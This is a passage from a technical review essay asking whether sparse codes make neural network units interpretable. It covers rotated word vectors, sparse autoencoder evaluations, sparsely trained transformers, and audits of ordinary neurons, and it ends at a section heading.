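The first part is large when a word has several large values, and the second is large when a dimension has large values for several words. The setting κ, between 0 and 1, determines the balance between the two parts.

This formula rewards a kind of sparsity, so rotation doesn't remove sparsity from the comparison. If the axes stay at right angles, each word's sum of squares is fixed. The first part then equals a constant minus the sum of all fourth powers, so with κ at 0 the method maximises that sum. Each word's share of that sum is the numerator of its kurtosis, and the denominator is fixed. The method therefore favours high population sparseness as measured by kurtosis, with greater weight on longer vectors.

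If two words have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, 1), turning the axes by 45 degrees changes them to (√2, 0) and (0, √2). This doubles each word's kurtosis without changing the vectors' lengths or the angle between them. With hundreds of thousands of words, rotation can't produce exact zeros this way, so L0 stays near 300 while a few values in each word's vector grow larger.

Park and colleagues used a distance ratio instead of human judges. It compares how far an intruder is from a dimension's top five words with how far those words are from one another. A ratio of 1 means the intruder fits as well as the top words. For word2vec's skip-gram vectors, the ratio rose from 1.258 to 1.596 with the best rotation. After rotation, one dimension's top words were *twitter*, *facebook*, *youtube*, *myspace* and *internet*. Scores on word similarity and analogies stayed exactly the same, because rotation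 doesn't change the angles between words.

With κ at 1, the ratio reached only 1.300. This setting penalises dimensions with many large values, but it puts little weight on lifetime sparseness, meaning the concentration of each dimension in a few words. With 306,491 words, the second part of the formula consists almost entirely of each dimension's squared total energy, so minimising it mainly makes the dimensions equally strong overall.

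Faruqui and colleagues' sparse vectors had a ratio of only 1.089, lower than that of the dense originals. This contradicts all three human tests of their method, in which people did better on the sparse vectors. Şenel and colleagues warn that measures calculated from the vectors alone may not reflect human judgement. The ratio is probably more reliable for comparing rotations, because orthogonal rotations preserve the distances between words, so only the choice of top words can change the score. Making vectors sparse changes those distances, and Templeton notes that the new distances are noisy.

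Park and colleagues also examined both ends of each rotated dimension. On average the two ends scored about equally well, but when one end of a dimension was clear, the other tended to be unclear (the rank correlation was −0.73 for the best rotation). Choosing the end with the larger values raised the average ratio from 1.596 to 2.442, which supports the idea that testing only the top end underrates dimensions with negative values. Yet adding a non-negativity constraint to Faruqui and colleagues' method made little difference. The ratio fell from 1.089 to 1.081 for skip-gram and rose from 1.050 to 1.074 for GloVe.

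Across individual dimensions, the ratio had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the average of the top five values. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether a dimension's values predict its clarity. However, that average isn't a measure of sparsity, because it depends on the dimension's scale. The correlation also doesn't show that people would find these dimensions clearer.

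Results from rotating word vectors suggest that better axes can make dimensions more coherent without adding dimensions, requiring non-negative values or setting many values to zero. Researchers could test how much of the human result this explains by giving people the same intrusion test on dense vectors, a rotated version of those vectors and a sparse version of them.

### Dimensions learned from human judgements

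In *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) built sparse vectors from human judgements instead of text. People saw pictures of three objects at a time and chose the odd one out. The researchers trained a model to predict these choices, giving each of 1,854 objects a sparse vector with no negative values. The vectors had 49 dimensions, which people could name and use to rate objects accurately.

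Naming and rating a dimension is stronger evidence of understanding it than finding an intruder among a few words with extreme values. But the model learned from people's judgments of which objects belong together, which gave its dimensions an advantage over those of vectors learned from text. The model was also both sparse and non-negative, so we can't tell from this result which property made the dimensions easy to name.

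## Do sparser autoencoders give clearer features?

Language models that grade autoencoders usually give the sparser ones higher interpretability scores. There is less evidence from people. Crowdworkers have rated autoencoder latents as clearer than neurons, but people did not judge one method at several levels of L0 in any of the studies below. At a lower L0, the autoencoder also captures less of the network's activity, and a latent may not activate on some inputs that fit its description. The usual scores barely reflect these problems.

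### Human ratings of latents and neurons

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers to rate the interpretability of latents and neurons from Pythia-70M, a small language model. The latents came from autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, with 64 latents per activation dimension. Some latents and neurons were sampled at random, and others came from circuits the researchers had traced for subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the teachers".

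The workers rated latents as significantly more interpretable than neurons. They also rated latents from the circuits higher than random ones, so someone tracing a particular behaviour may find clearer latents than the dictionary's average.

These judges were people, but their ratings have the usual limits, and what they show depends on the baseline. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of the model's activations, even where no nonlinearity acts on it. Like the raw dimensions of word vectors, such coordinates may not correspond to anything meaningful. The ratings therefore don't settle the 2026 dispute over whether the neurons inside a model's layers are clear enough to use directly. They support choosing an autoencoder over raw coordinates but don't show how sparse it should be.

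### Changing L0 within one method

*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) compared TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders with 65,536 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B. A language model scored them on SAEBench's detection test. Both kinds scored higher with 32 active latents per token than with 128.

The researchers also trained an autoencoder with a different loss. An ordinary TopK autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations well only when all k latents are in use. The hierarchical loss averages the errors from using the strongest latent alone, the strongest two, and so on up to k:

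$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ is the reconstruction from the j strongest latents. For the earlier activation vector (1, 1), with k = 2, two latents along the axes give an exact reconstruction, so the ordinary loss is zero. The hierarchical loss is 0.5, because the first latent alone leaves an error of 1. A single latent along the diagonal makes both losses zero. The hierarchical loss thus favours latents that can reconstruct an input well in small numbers, although it allows as many active latents as the ordinary loss.

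Balagansky and colleagues trained this hierarchical autoencoder once, then ran it with either 32 or 128 active latents. Its interpretability score was almost the same at both settings, so L0 alone doesn't determine the score. The directions of the weaker active latents became more similar in the ordinary TopK autoencoder but less similar in the hierarchical one. Several weak latents in the ordinary version may have jointly represented one feature, which would make each of them harder to describe.

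Part of the steadiness may come from how SAEBench chooses its active passages. It takes them from a latent's strongest activations and from a sample weighted towards strong ones. Going from 32 to 128 active latents in the same autoencoder adds only weaker activations, which the test seldom includes. Small differences between the ordinary autoencoders are also less certain than they look, because Chanin's audit found that comparisons between single runs need a gap of at least 0.016.

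*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compares graded latents with binary ones, which are set to exactly 1 whenever they are active, at the same k. The experiments mainly use transcoders, which predict a layer's output. A language model scored how interpretable the latents were. At every k tested, binary latents scored at least as well as graded ones, but they reconstructed the layer less accurately.

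For a given L0, the Gini index, Hoyer measure and kurtosis are lowest when all nonzero activations are equal. A binary code is therefore less sparse by these three measures than a graded code with the same L0, yet its latents scored no worse.

The advantage disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it fired. In one layer, the most active binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens, while no graded latent fired on more than 10%. These frequent binary latents tended to score low. The researchers suspect that these latents had taken on information once carried by weak activations.

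### Comparing architectures

L0 also complicates comparisons between kinds of autoencoder. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, trained several kinds with settings taken from SAEBench. They set the L0 of the TopK versions at 50, 100 or 200, but the JumpReLU versions, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, had a median L0 of 691. A difference in score between these two groups could therefore come from the architecture or from L0. Zhang and Wang note that SAEBench's interpretability score rarely separates architectures clearly.

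Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, tried to do without a judge. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories about 1,000 subjects. In one pair, the first story features an immensely powerful computer and the second a device that can't add two numbers. A contrastive score C records the largest difference between the stories in any latent's average activation. An independence score I records the largest departure from a latent's average over all the stories. The final score is

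$$C+I-0.25\,S$$

where S is "sparsity". Gulko and colleagues don't define S. It is lowest for the widest autoencoders, and they treat it as a penalty, so it probably reflects how many latents are active, or what share of them. On that reading a high S means a dense code, the reverse of what the name suggests.

Gulko and colleagues report that the final score falls as S rises, but this is partly because the formula subtracts S. A better clue is that subtracting S raised the score's rank correlation with SAEBench from 0.55 to 0.71 across 48 autoencoders. They chose the weight of 0.25 to maximise agreement on those same autoencoders, but subtracting S at full weight still gave 0.68. If S reflects active latents, this fits the finding that language models give sparser autoencoders higher scores.

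However, the published formulas can't be complete. They rescale each set of differences to between 0 and 1 and then take the largest, which would make C and I equal 1 for every autoencoder, but the worked example gives values of 109 and 196.

CE-Bench rates TopK and p-annealing, an L1-like method, highest. Without a definition of S, it's hard to tell how much of their lead is due to L0.

### What a sparser code leaves out

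Fewer active latents generally mean a less accurate reconstruction. A common measure of the effect is loss recovered, which compares how well the language model predicts text with its own activations, with the autoencoder's reconstruction in their place, and with the activations set to zero.

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{\text{loss}_{\text{zero}}-\text{loss}_{\text{SAE}}}{\text{loss}_{\text{zero}}-\text{loss}_{\text{original}}}$$

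If the three losses are 3.0, 3.4 and 11.0, the autoencoder recovers 7.6 / 8.0, or 95%.

Zhang and Wang used loss recovered to measure completeness and SAEBench's interpretability score to measure whether each latent has a single meaning. Across 246 autoencoders for two language models, the two measures had a rank correlation of −0.66. Among the smallest autoencoders, with 4,096 latents, it was −0.88. Autoencoders that preserved more of the language model's behaviour thus tended to have latents that were harder to describe.

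L0 is a likely common cause, since raising k improves reconstruction and, in Balagansky and colleagues' ordinary autoencoders, lowers the interpretability score. But the 246 autoencoders also differed in architecture, and the correlation doesn't control for L0. The trade-off between reconstruction and interpretability was weaker in wider dictionaries, perhaps because they can give more subjects their own latent. The hierarchical autoencoder reconstructed at least as well as separately trained ones at every L0 up to 128, and its interpretability score changed little.

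The term "single meaning" also overstates what the score measures. Zhang and Wang point out that a latent that responds to five unrelated things can score well if its description lists all five.

They also found that as L0 fell, a few latents accounted for a larger share of the total activation. In GPT-2 Small, this happened in 17 of 18 combinations of width and architecture. They ask whether sparsity breaks activity into finer parts or mostly silences the weaker latents.

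Some of the pattern follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose one latent is always active at strength 5. It supplies 5% of the total activation when 95 other latents are active at strength 1 each, and 10% when only 45 are, even though its own activation is the same.

To test whether such dominant latents are clear, Zhang and Wang gave a language model a description of at most 15 words and three passages that activated the latent to different degrees. The model had to rank the passages by activation, and random guessing would succeed one time in six. It succeeded 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was 5 to 6 points for TopK and BatchTopK, while JumpReLU and one other architecture showed no gap. The difference is modest, but it affects the latents that matter most for reading a sparse code, because they supply much of the activation on each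 input.

### Latents that miss cases

A latent with a high interpretability score may still fail to activate on many inputs of the kind that activates it. Someone who uses a latent to detect harmful requests needs to know how many it misses.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured the sensitivity of latents in autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent and asked it to write ten more like them. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They didn't give the model a written description of the latent, because an overly broad description could make the latent seem insensitive when it wasn't.

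In one large autoencoder, 1,347 latents had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Interpretability and sensitivity were weakly correlated (0.24). A latent can therefore score high on interpretability and still fail to activate on most text about its subject, though such latents were uncommon.

The low figures could have meant that the language model had written poor examples, so Tian and colleagues had people check. The annotators, who included one of the researchers, compared 102 texts with a latent's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. The annotators judged only whether the texts matched, and the interpretability scores still came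 from a language model.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Among dictionaries of the same size, it was slightly higher when L0 was higher. (Tian and colleagues write that sensitivity increases with "sparsity", by which they mean L0.) Both trends held when the researchers controlled for how often latents fire. But the averages exclude latents that appeared in too few texts and ones that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. These filters removed 79% of latents in the largest dictionaries.

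### Absorption

One cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a specific latent is active in place of a general one on some inputs. A latent for mathematics might be active on geometry and calculus but not on algebra, because a latent for algebra is active there instead.

Sparsity training favours an algebra latent whose direction also includes the mathematics feature, because that latent can represent an algebra text on its own, with a lower L0 and L1 than two separate latents would need. It favours a single diagonal latent for the activation vector (1, 1) for the same reason.

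The table compares the two arrangements on a hypothetical set of 1,000 passages, of which 100 are about mathematics, including 20 about algebra. It assumes that a judge applies the description "mathematics" perfectly.

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that activate the mathematics latent | 100 | 80 |
| Average L0 from the two latents | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Balanced detection accuracy for "mathematics" | 100% | 98.9% |
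| Share of mathematics passages that activate the latent | 100% | 80% |

Absorption lowers L0 and density, but it hardly affects the detection score, because the 20 missed passages are a small part of the 920 that don't activate the latent. The problem is visible only in the last row. A researcher who runs an L0 sweep and measures only sparsity and detection scores could therefore mistake absorption for an improvement.

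Absorption would explain both of Tian and colleagues' trends. A tighter limit on active latents increases the incentive to represent an input with one latent, and a wider dictionary has more specialized latents that can take over cases from a general one. But they didn't measure how much of the loss came from absorption, and their test could miss some absorption. If none of a latent's examples involve algebra, a language model asked for similar texts may not write about algebra either.

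The hierarchical loss might encourage absorption as well, since it rewards reconstructing an input with a single latent. Balagansky and colleagues didn't test for this, so the autoencoder's steady interpretability score doesn't show that its latents fully cover their subjects.

### When a larger budget lowers sensitivity

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (September 2026) reached the opposite result about L0 in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with three widths and three values of k, repeating each combination three times. They then checked whether a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. The table gives results for rare latents, which they define as active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, averaged over the three widths. A near tie means the last latent in the top k exceeded the next one by less than 0.01.

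| k | Sensitivity of rare latents | Texts with a near tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Width made a difference of only about 2 percentage points. Reconstruction improved as k grew, with the error in the widest autoencoders falling from 1.35 to 0.89. Choosing k by reconstruction alone would therefore have led to the setting with the least reliable rare latents.

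Latents appear to drop out because, with k = 128, those near the cutoff have such similar scores that a small change in wording can reorder them. In one case, paraphrasing the sentence moved a latent from 128th place, only 0.022 above the cutoff, to 155th. Across all cases, latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those farthest above it 0.6% of the time.

Several differences could explain why the two sensitivity studies disagree. Tian and colleagues' main results come from JumpReLU autoencoders, in which a latent activates if it passes its own threshold, regardless of how it ranks against other latents. Their smaller comparison included TopK autoencoders and showed the same trend, but the results were noisy. They also averaged over all the latents that passed their filters, while Huang and colleagues found the decline mainly in one frequency band.

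The latents in that band may differ at each k. For a fixed width, going from k = 32 to k = 128 can raise average density fourfold, so some latents that were too rare for the band at k = 32 enter it at k = 128. Some of the decline could therefore come from the change in which latents are in the band. Huang and colleagues also trained the autoencoders on single tokens but tested sensitivity on the average activation of a whole text, which the autoencoders hadn't learned to reconstruct.

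Huang and colleagues then added a training term that keeps the latents active on a text ranked above their closest competitors on its paraphrase. With k still at 128, sensitivity on new texts rose from 0.467 to 0.555, and reconstruction barely changed. The same term gave no gain on the larger Gemma 2 9B. Reliability can improve in some models without a change in L0. No people took part in these tests, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether the latents that dropped out represent anything a person would miss.

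### Does a clearer latent do more?

People often want interpretable latents for uses such as steering a language model. Steering adds a latent's direction to the model's activations while it generates text, to try to shift the text toward the latent's subject.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five architectures and six L0 levels. A language model produced the SAEBench interpretability scores. A language model also gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a single very low rating reduces it sharply.

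Kendall's coefficient between the autoencoders' interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, on a scale from −1 (the two scores rank every pair of autoencoders in opposite order) to 1 (they rank every pair the same way). The autoencoder with the higher interpretability score therefore also steered better in about 65% of pairs. This correlation depended on L0.

| Approximate L0 | Kendall's coefficient | p |
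|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

Each row covers only 15 autoencoders, and only the first row's coefficient is clearly different from zero. The coefficient averaged 0.17 across the six levels, with a confidence interval that included zero. Some of the overall link may therefore arise because L0 affects both scores.

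Wang and colleagues next selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised steering scores by about 53% compared with the best earlier method, and the link with interpretability fell to about zero. Their overview of the method describes this link as one between interpretability and the gain from selection. If so, interpretability doesn't predict how much an autoencoder benefits from selection, but it may still predict how well the selected latents steer.

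A weak link isn't surprising, because the interpretability score doesn't measure a latent's effect on the output. Quirke and colleagues tested that effect more directly by sorting latents into groups by interpretability score, with about the same number of activations in each, and removing one group at a time. Removing either of the two highest-scoring groups affected the language model's predictions differently from removing the others, and Quirke and colleagues take this as a sign that the clearest latents have more influence. Across the remaining groups, interpretability made almost no difference.

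Other uses depend more on completeness. In RAVEL, one of SAEBench's tests, researchers swap selected latents between two entities, such as two cities, to change one attribute without changing the others. Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of 0.97 between success on this test and loss recovered. The test feeds the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the language model, so an attribute the autoencoder doesn't capture can't be swapped.

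The pattern reversed for unlearning, where researchers remove latents to make a model forget dangerous biology but keep its general knowledge. Unlearning success correlated at 0.49 with the interpretability score and at −0.56 with loss recovered. So an autoencoder chosen for clear latents may work for one task but not another.

Human judgement of latents has proved useful in at least one experiment. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then inspected the latents the classifier relied on and removed those they judged irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 62% to 88%, and the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession rose from 24% to 76%. The method depends on a person recognising which latents are about gender. Marks and colleagues didn't repeat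 the experiment on autoencoders with different L0 values, which would test whether extra sparsity makes those latents easier to recognise or prevents a person from removing some of the gender information.

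## Does training the network itself to be sparse make its neurons clearer?

Training small networks to be sparse does make their neurons clearer, as measured by a language-model judge and computed similarity scores, but people have judged few of these neurons. An autoencoder only approximates the network it describes. A network trained to work with few active neurons needs no such approximation, because the units people read are the ones that do the computing. Training such a network has a drawback, though, and by late 2026 several researchers were arguing that ordinary neurons are already clear enough.

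### Eight active neurons per layer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. The neurons of a language model sit in blocks called MLPs. Each block computes one number per neuron from an input vector $\mathbf{x}$, sets negative numbers to zero and combines the rest into an output. The researchers added the TopK rule from autoencoders:

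$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x})=V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x}))$$

Their main network has 8,192 neurons per layer, and at most eight are active on any token, so the average density is about 0.1%. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers reset any neuron that almost never fired, but 3.5% were still dead at the end.

The language model GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons and did a detection test on each, with ten passages that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. The score is the model's average accuracy, and random guessing gives 0.5.

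| Network | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | none | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, matched for loss | 1,024 | none | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, matched for width | 8,192 | none | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The matched networks help rule out two other explanations. The loss-matched network predicts text as well as the sparse one but scores much lower, which suggests that the sparse network's neurons aren't simple just because it has learned little. Widening the dense network from 1,024 to 8,192 neurons, which might let each neuron specialise, raises the score by only 0.06. Adding TopK at that width raises it by another 0.20. Neither baseline matches the sparse network on both loss and width, because a dense network of the same width predicts text better.

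Korznikov and colleagues trained 28 sparse networks with different widths and limits on active neurons, but the comparison includes only one of them. It therefore can't show whether a limit of eight gives clearer neurons than a limit of 64, or whether a narrow sparse network would also have clear neurons. Bricken and colleagues' networks with a single active neuron were still polysemantic, so a tight limit isn't always enough to make neurons clear. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that a network limited to eight active neurons can reach the same loss as one limited to 64 if it has about 2.3 times as many neurons.

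It is unclear whether people would find the same difference as the judge. Some of the 0.20 may also arise because detection tests favor rarely active units.

The researchers themselves examined 20 neurons, four per layer, at both weak and strong activations, and found a specific concept for each. One neuron responds to the moral at the end of a story, and even at a tenth of its maximum it fires in phrases such as "learned their lesson". Another responds to the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "they saw something beautiful – a rainbow", but at a tenth of its maximum it also fires in a sentence about a prince who feels tired. The first neuron is active on 0.03% of tokens and the second on 0.45%, but two neurons are too few to show that neurons that fire less often stay clearer at weak activations.

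The researchers knew which neurons produced each output, so they could check how well an autoencoder recovered those neurons. They gave the autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct limit of eight. The latent closest to each neuron's output direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which works from the layer's input, reached 0.709. Training the network to be sparse avoids this mismatch, at least for the neurons.

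### A sparsity penalty in image networks

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, tested a milder form of sparsity. Their tool, SemanticLens, collects the image patches that activate a neuron most and passes them through a model such as CLIP, which gives images with similar meanings similar vectors. Clarity is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of the $m$ resulting vectors:

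$$\text{clarity}=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{v}_j)$$

The tool measures polysemanticity by sorting the vectors into two clusters, summing each cluster, and subtracting the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. Suppose a neuron's top four patches are two identical ones of cats and two identical ones of cars, and the cat vectors are at right angles to the car vectors. Its clarity is ⅓ and its polysemanticity is 1. If a second neuron has a single loose theme, with a similarity of ⅓ between every pair of patches, its clarity is also ⅓, but its polysemanticity is only 0.5.

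More than 218 crowd workers judged such patches, and the computed measures correlated with their judgements at above 0.74. The measures were often more accurate than the workers at picking the odd concept out of three, though Dreyer and colleagues note that paid workers may hurry. Clarity and polysemanticity, like the two-choice task, cover only a neuron's strongest activity.

When the researchers trained networks with an L1 penalty on activations, the neurons became clearer, less polysemantic and less similar to one another. Rescaling the activations alone would also lower L1, but it would not change which patches activate each neuron most, so the penalty must have changed what the neurons respond to.

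Drop-out, which randomly switches off some units at each training step, also made neurons clearer in one network, VGG-13, without a penalty on activity. It made them more redundant too, probably because the network couldn't rely on any single neuron. Two other networks, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, changed little. These results come from the computed measures, so they depend on those measures still agreeing with people's judgments for the newly trained networks.

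That agreement may not extend to comparisons between architectures. Dreyer and colleagues found clearer neurons in ResNets than in vision transformers, and suggest the reason is that ResNets set negative activations to zero. In Zimmermann and colleagues' two-choice test, people did about equally well on both. The studies used different tasks and sampled different layers, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

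### Sparse weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the connections between units sparse (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

The researchers mainly measure interpretability by the size of circuits rather than the clarity of neurons. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, a program searched for the smallest set of units that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same loss. This comparison involved no human judgment, and the researchers acknowledge that a compact circuit isn't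 necessarily understandable.

The researchers examined three of the circuits themselves, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. In the circuit for closing strings, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and a later part of the model copies that signal to the end of the string.

In another circuit, a unit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.05 over 40, which is lower than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. The researchers predicted that the model would misjudge long nested lists, and both it and dense models of similar ability did. A successful prediction is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible label. The prediction also depended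 on how strongly the unit was active, which L0 and density don't measure.

Only some units in the circuits had a single meaning across all the training text. The models' activations were constrained as well as their weights, with only a quarter kept at most points. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between ability and circuit size. With sparse weights, models could keep more units active before the units became polysemantic. The kurtosis of activations in the main pathway between layers also rose as the weights became sparser. The effects of the two kinds of sparsity are therefore hard to separate.

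Small circuits don't require sparse weights. In Korznikov and colleagues' network, which has sparse activations but ordinary weights, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to preserve at least 95% of the next word's probability for 15 of 16 sentences. The median was 12 neurons. But Korznikov and colleagues searched for circuits one sentence at a time, while Gao and colleagues required each circuit to work across a whole task.

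*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the question from neurons to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. If 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, that rule alone makes 99.9% of all weights interpretable, so the figure for non-zero weights is more informative.

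Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse-weight models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

Cammarata thinks training the network to be sparse is unnecessary. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, often with related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

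The 90% figure counts poles, so it could be true even if most whole neurons were polysemantic. For example, a neuron whose positive pole responds to ships and whose negative pole responds to tax law would count as two single-topic poles, despite the topics being unrelated.

Cammarata warns that the estimate also depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. It rises to about 97% in smaller samples that include only strong activations. Some jobs are related mainly through their history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", so someone who saw only the final examples might not recognise a single concept.

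Cammarata also retrained an improved version of the image network Inception v1 at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. The smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but these didn't combine unrelated things. Korznikov and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained 1,024 dense neurons to imitate a layer of 8,192 sparse ones. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, and one combined body parts with expressions of time. Imitating another layer instead of learning to predict text may have forced the dense neurons to mix concepts that ordinary training would keep apart.

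In the companion study by Tigges and colleagues, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. A judge model used these descriptions to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison was with random text, which is the easiest contrast.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, define a neuron's meaning by its output. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running state. They translated these vectors into words to see what each neuron contributed. One neuron adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel writer. It does so when its activation is negative, so one has to reverse its vector to read it correctly. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John.

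### Sparsity or sign?

Activation sparsity can't directly explain Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, because a neuron that fired on every token would still add the same vector or its reverse. The sign of the activation matters much more, since it determines which of the two the neuron adds. But a person may still be unable to predict when the neuron will fire.

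For Cammarata's poles, sign and sparsity probably both matter. Separating the signs doesn't make activity very sparse. A neuron that is positive on 60% of tokens and negative on 40% has poles with densities of 60% and 40%, and the average is 50% for any neuron that is never exactly zero. Much of the remaining sparsity comes from focusing on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. By definition, 6% of every neuron's activations fall in these ranges, so density there can't distinguish clear neurons from unclear ones. A useful measure would capture how much stronger the extreme activations are than the rest, and kurtosis comes closer to doing that.

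The TinyStories results also suggest that separating positive from negative activations isn't enough to make neurons clear. The dense networks in that study set negative activations to zero, so each neuron has only positive ones, yet the widest dense network scored 0.667, compared with 0.866 for the sparse network. These networks were tiny, and the judge had to sort weaker activations as well as strong ones, so the gap might be smaller in a large model or among only the strongest activations.

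Some of the neurons' apparent clarity may come from how a model distributes its inputs. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture of experts, a model in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. If a group receives only a narrow range of tokens, its neurons will look selective whatever they compute. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens in two other mixture-of-experts models with a simple clustering method instead of the router, neurons looked almost as selective. The effect may be weaker in the Qwen model, where a token's destination depends less on which token it is. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

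Neurons can be useful even if some of their activity remains unexplained. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did, without any sparsity training.

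## Can a code be sparse and mean nothing?

A code can be sparse and mean nothing, because a sparsity measure depends on how strongly a unit responds but not on what it responds to. A meaningless unit can therefore have the same score as an interpretable one. Under certain conditions, though, a sparse code recovers the causes behind the data.

### Shuffling the responses

Suppose a unit responds to three of six sentences, and we then reorder its responses at random.

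| Sentence | Original unit | Shuffled unit |
|---|---|---|
| The dog barked all night | 5 | 0 |
| A puppy chewed the shoe | 3 | 1 |
| The wolf raised its head | 1 | 0 |
| The bank closed at noon | 0 | 5 |
| Rain fell on the harbour | 0 | 0 |
| Solve the equation for x | 0 | 3 |

Both columns contain a 5, a 3, a 1 and three zeros, so both have a density of 0.5, a kurtosis of 2.21 in its usual statistical form, a Hoyer score of 0.640 and a Gini index of 0.648. The first unit is easy to name, but the second responds to a bank, an equation and a puppy. A unit that responds to ten inputs out of a thousand has a density of 1%, whichever ten they are. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten, and very few have a common theme.

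Population measures have the same weakness. As the four-by-four matrices showed, shuffling the values within a row doesn't change the row's score, but a unit that used to respond to dogs could now have any of the row's values.

Using lifetime and population measures together doesn't help either. If we give each input the entire row that belonged to another input, every row and column keeps its values. Dispersal, the pseudosparseness index and the correlations between units also stay the same, but no unit responds to anything in particular.

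This argument shows that sparsity can't guarantee meaning, but sparse codes could still tend to be meaningful in practice, because training doesn't produce shuffled codes. An autoencoder has to compute its latents from a network's activations and then reconstruct those activations from the latents, and a shuffled code would reconstruct the wrong ones. Experiments are needed to measure how meaningful this requirement makes the latents.

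### Autoencoders fitted to untrained networks

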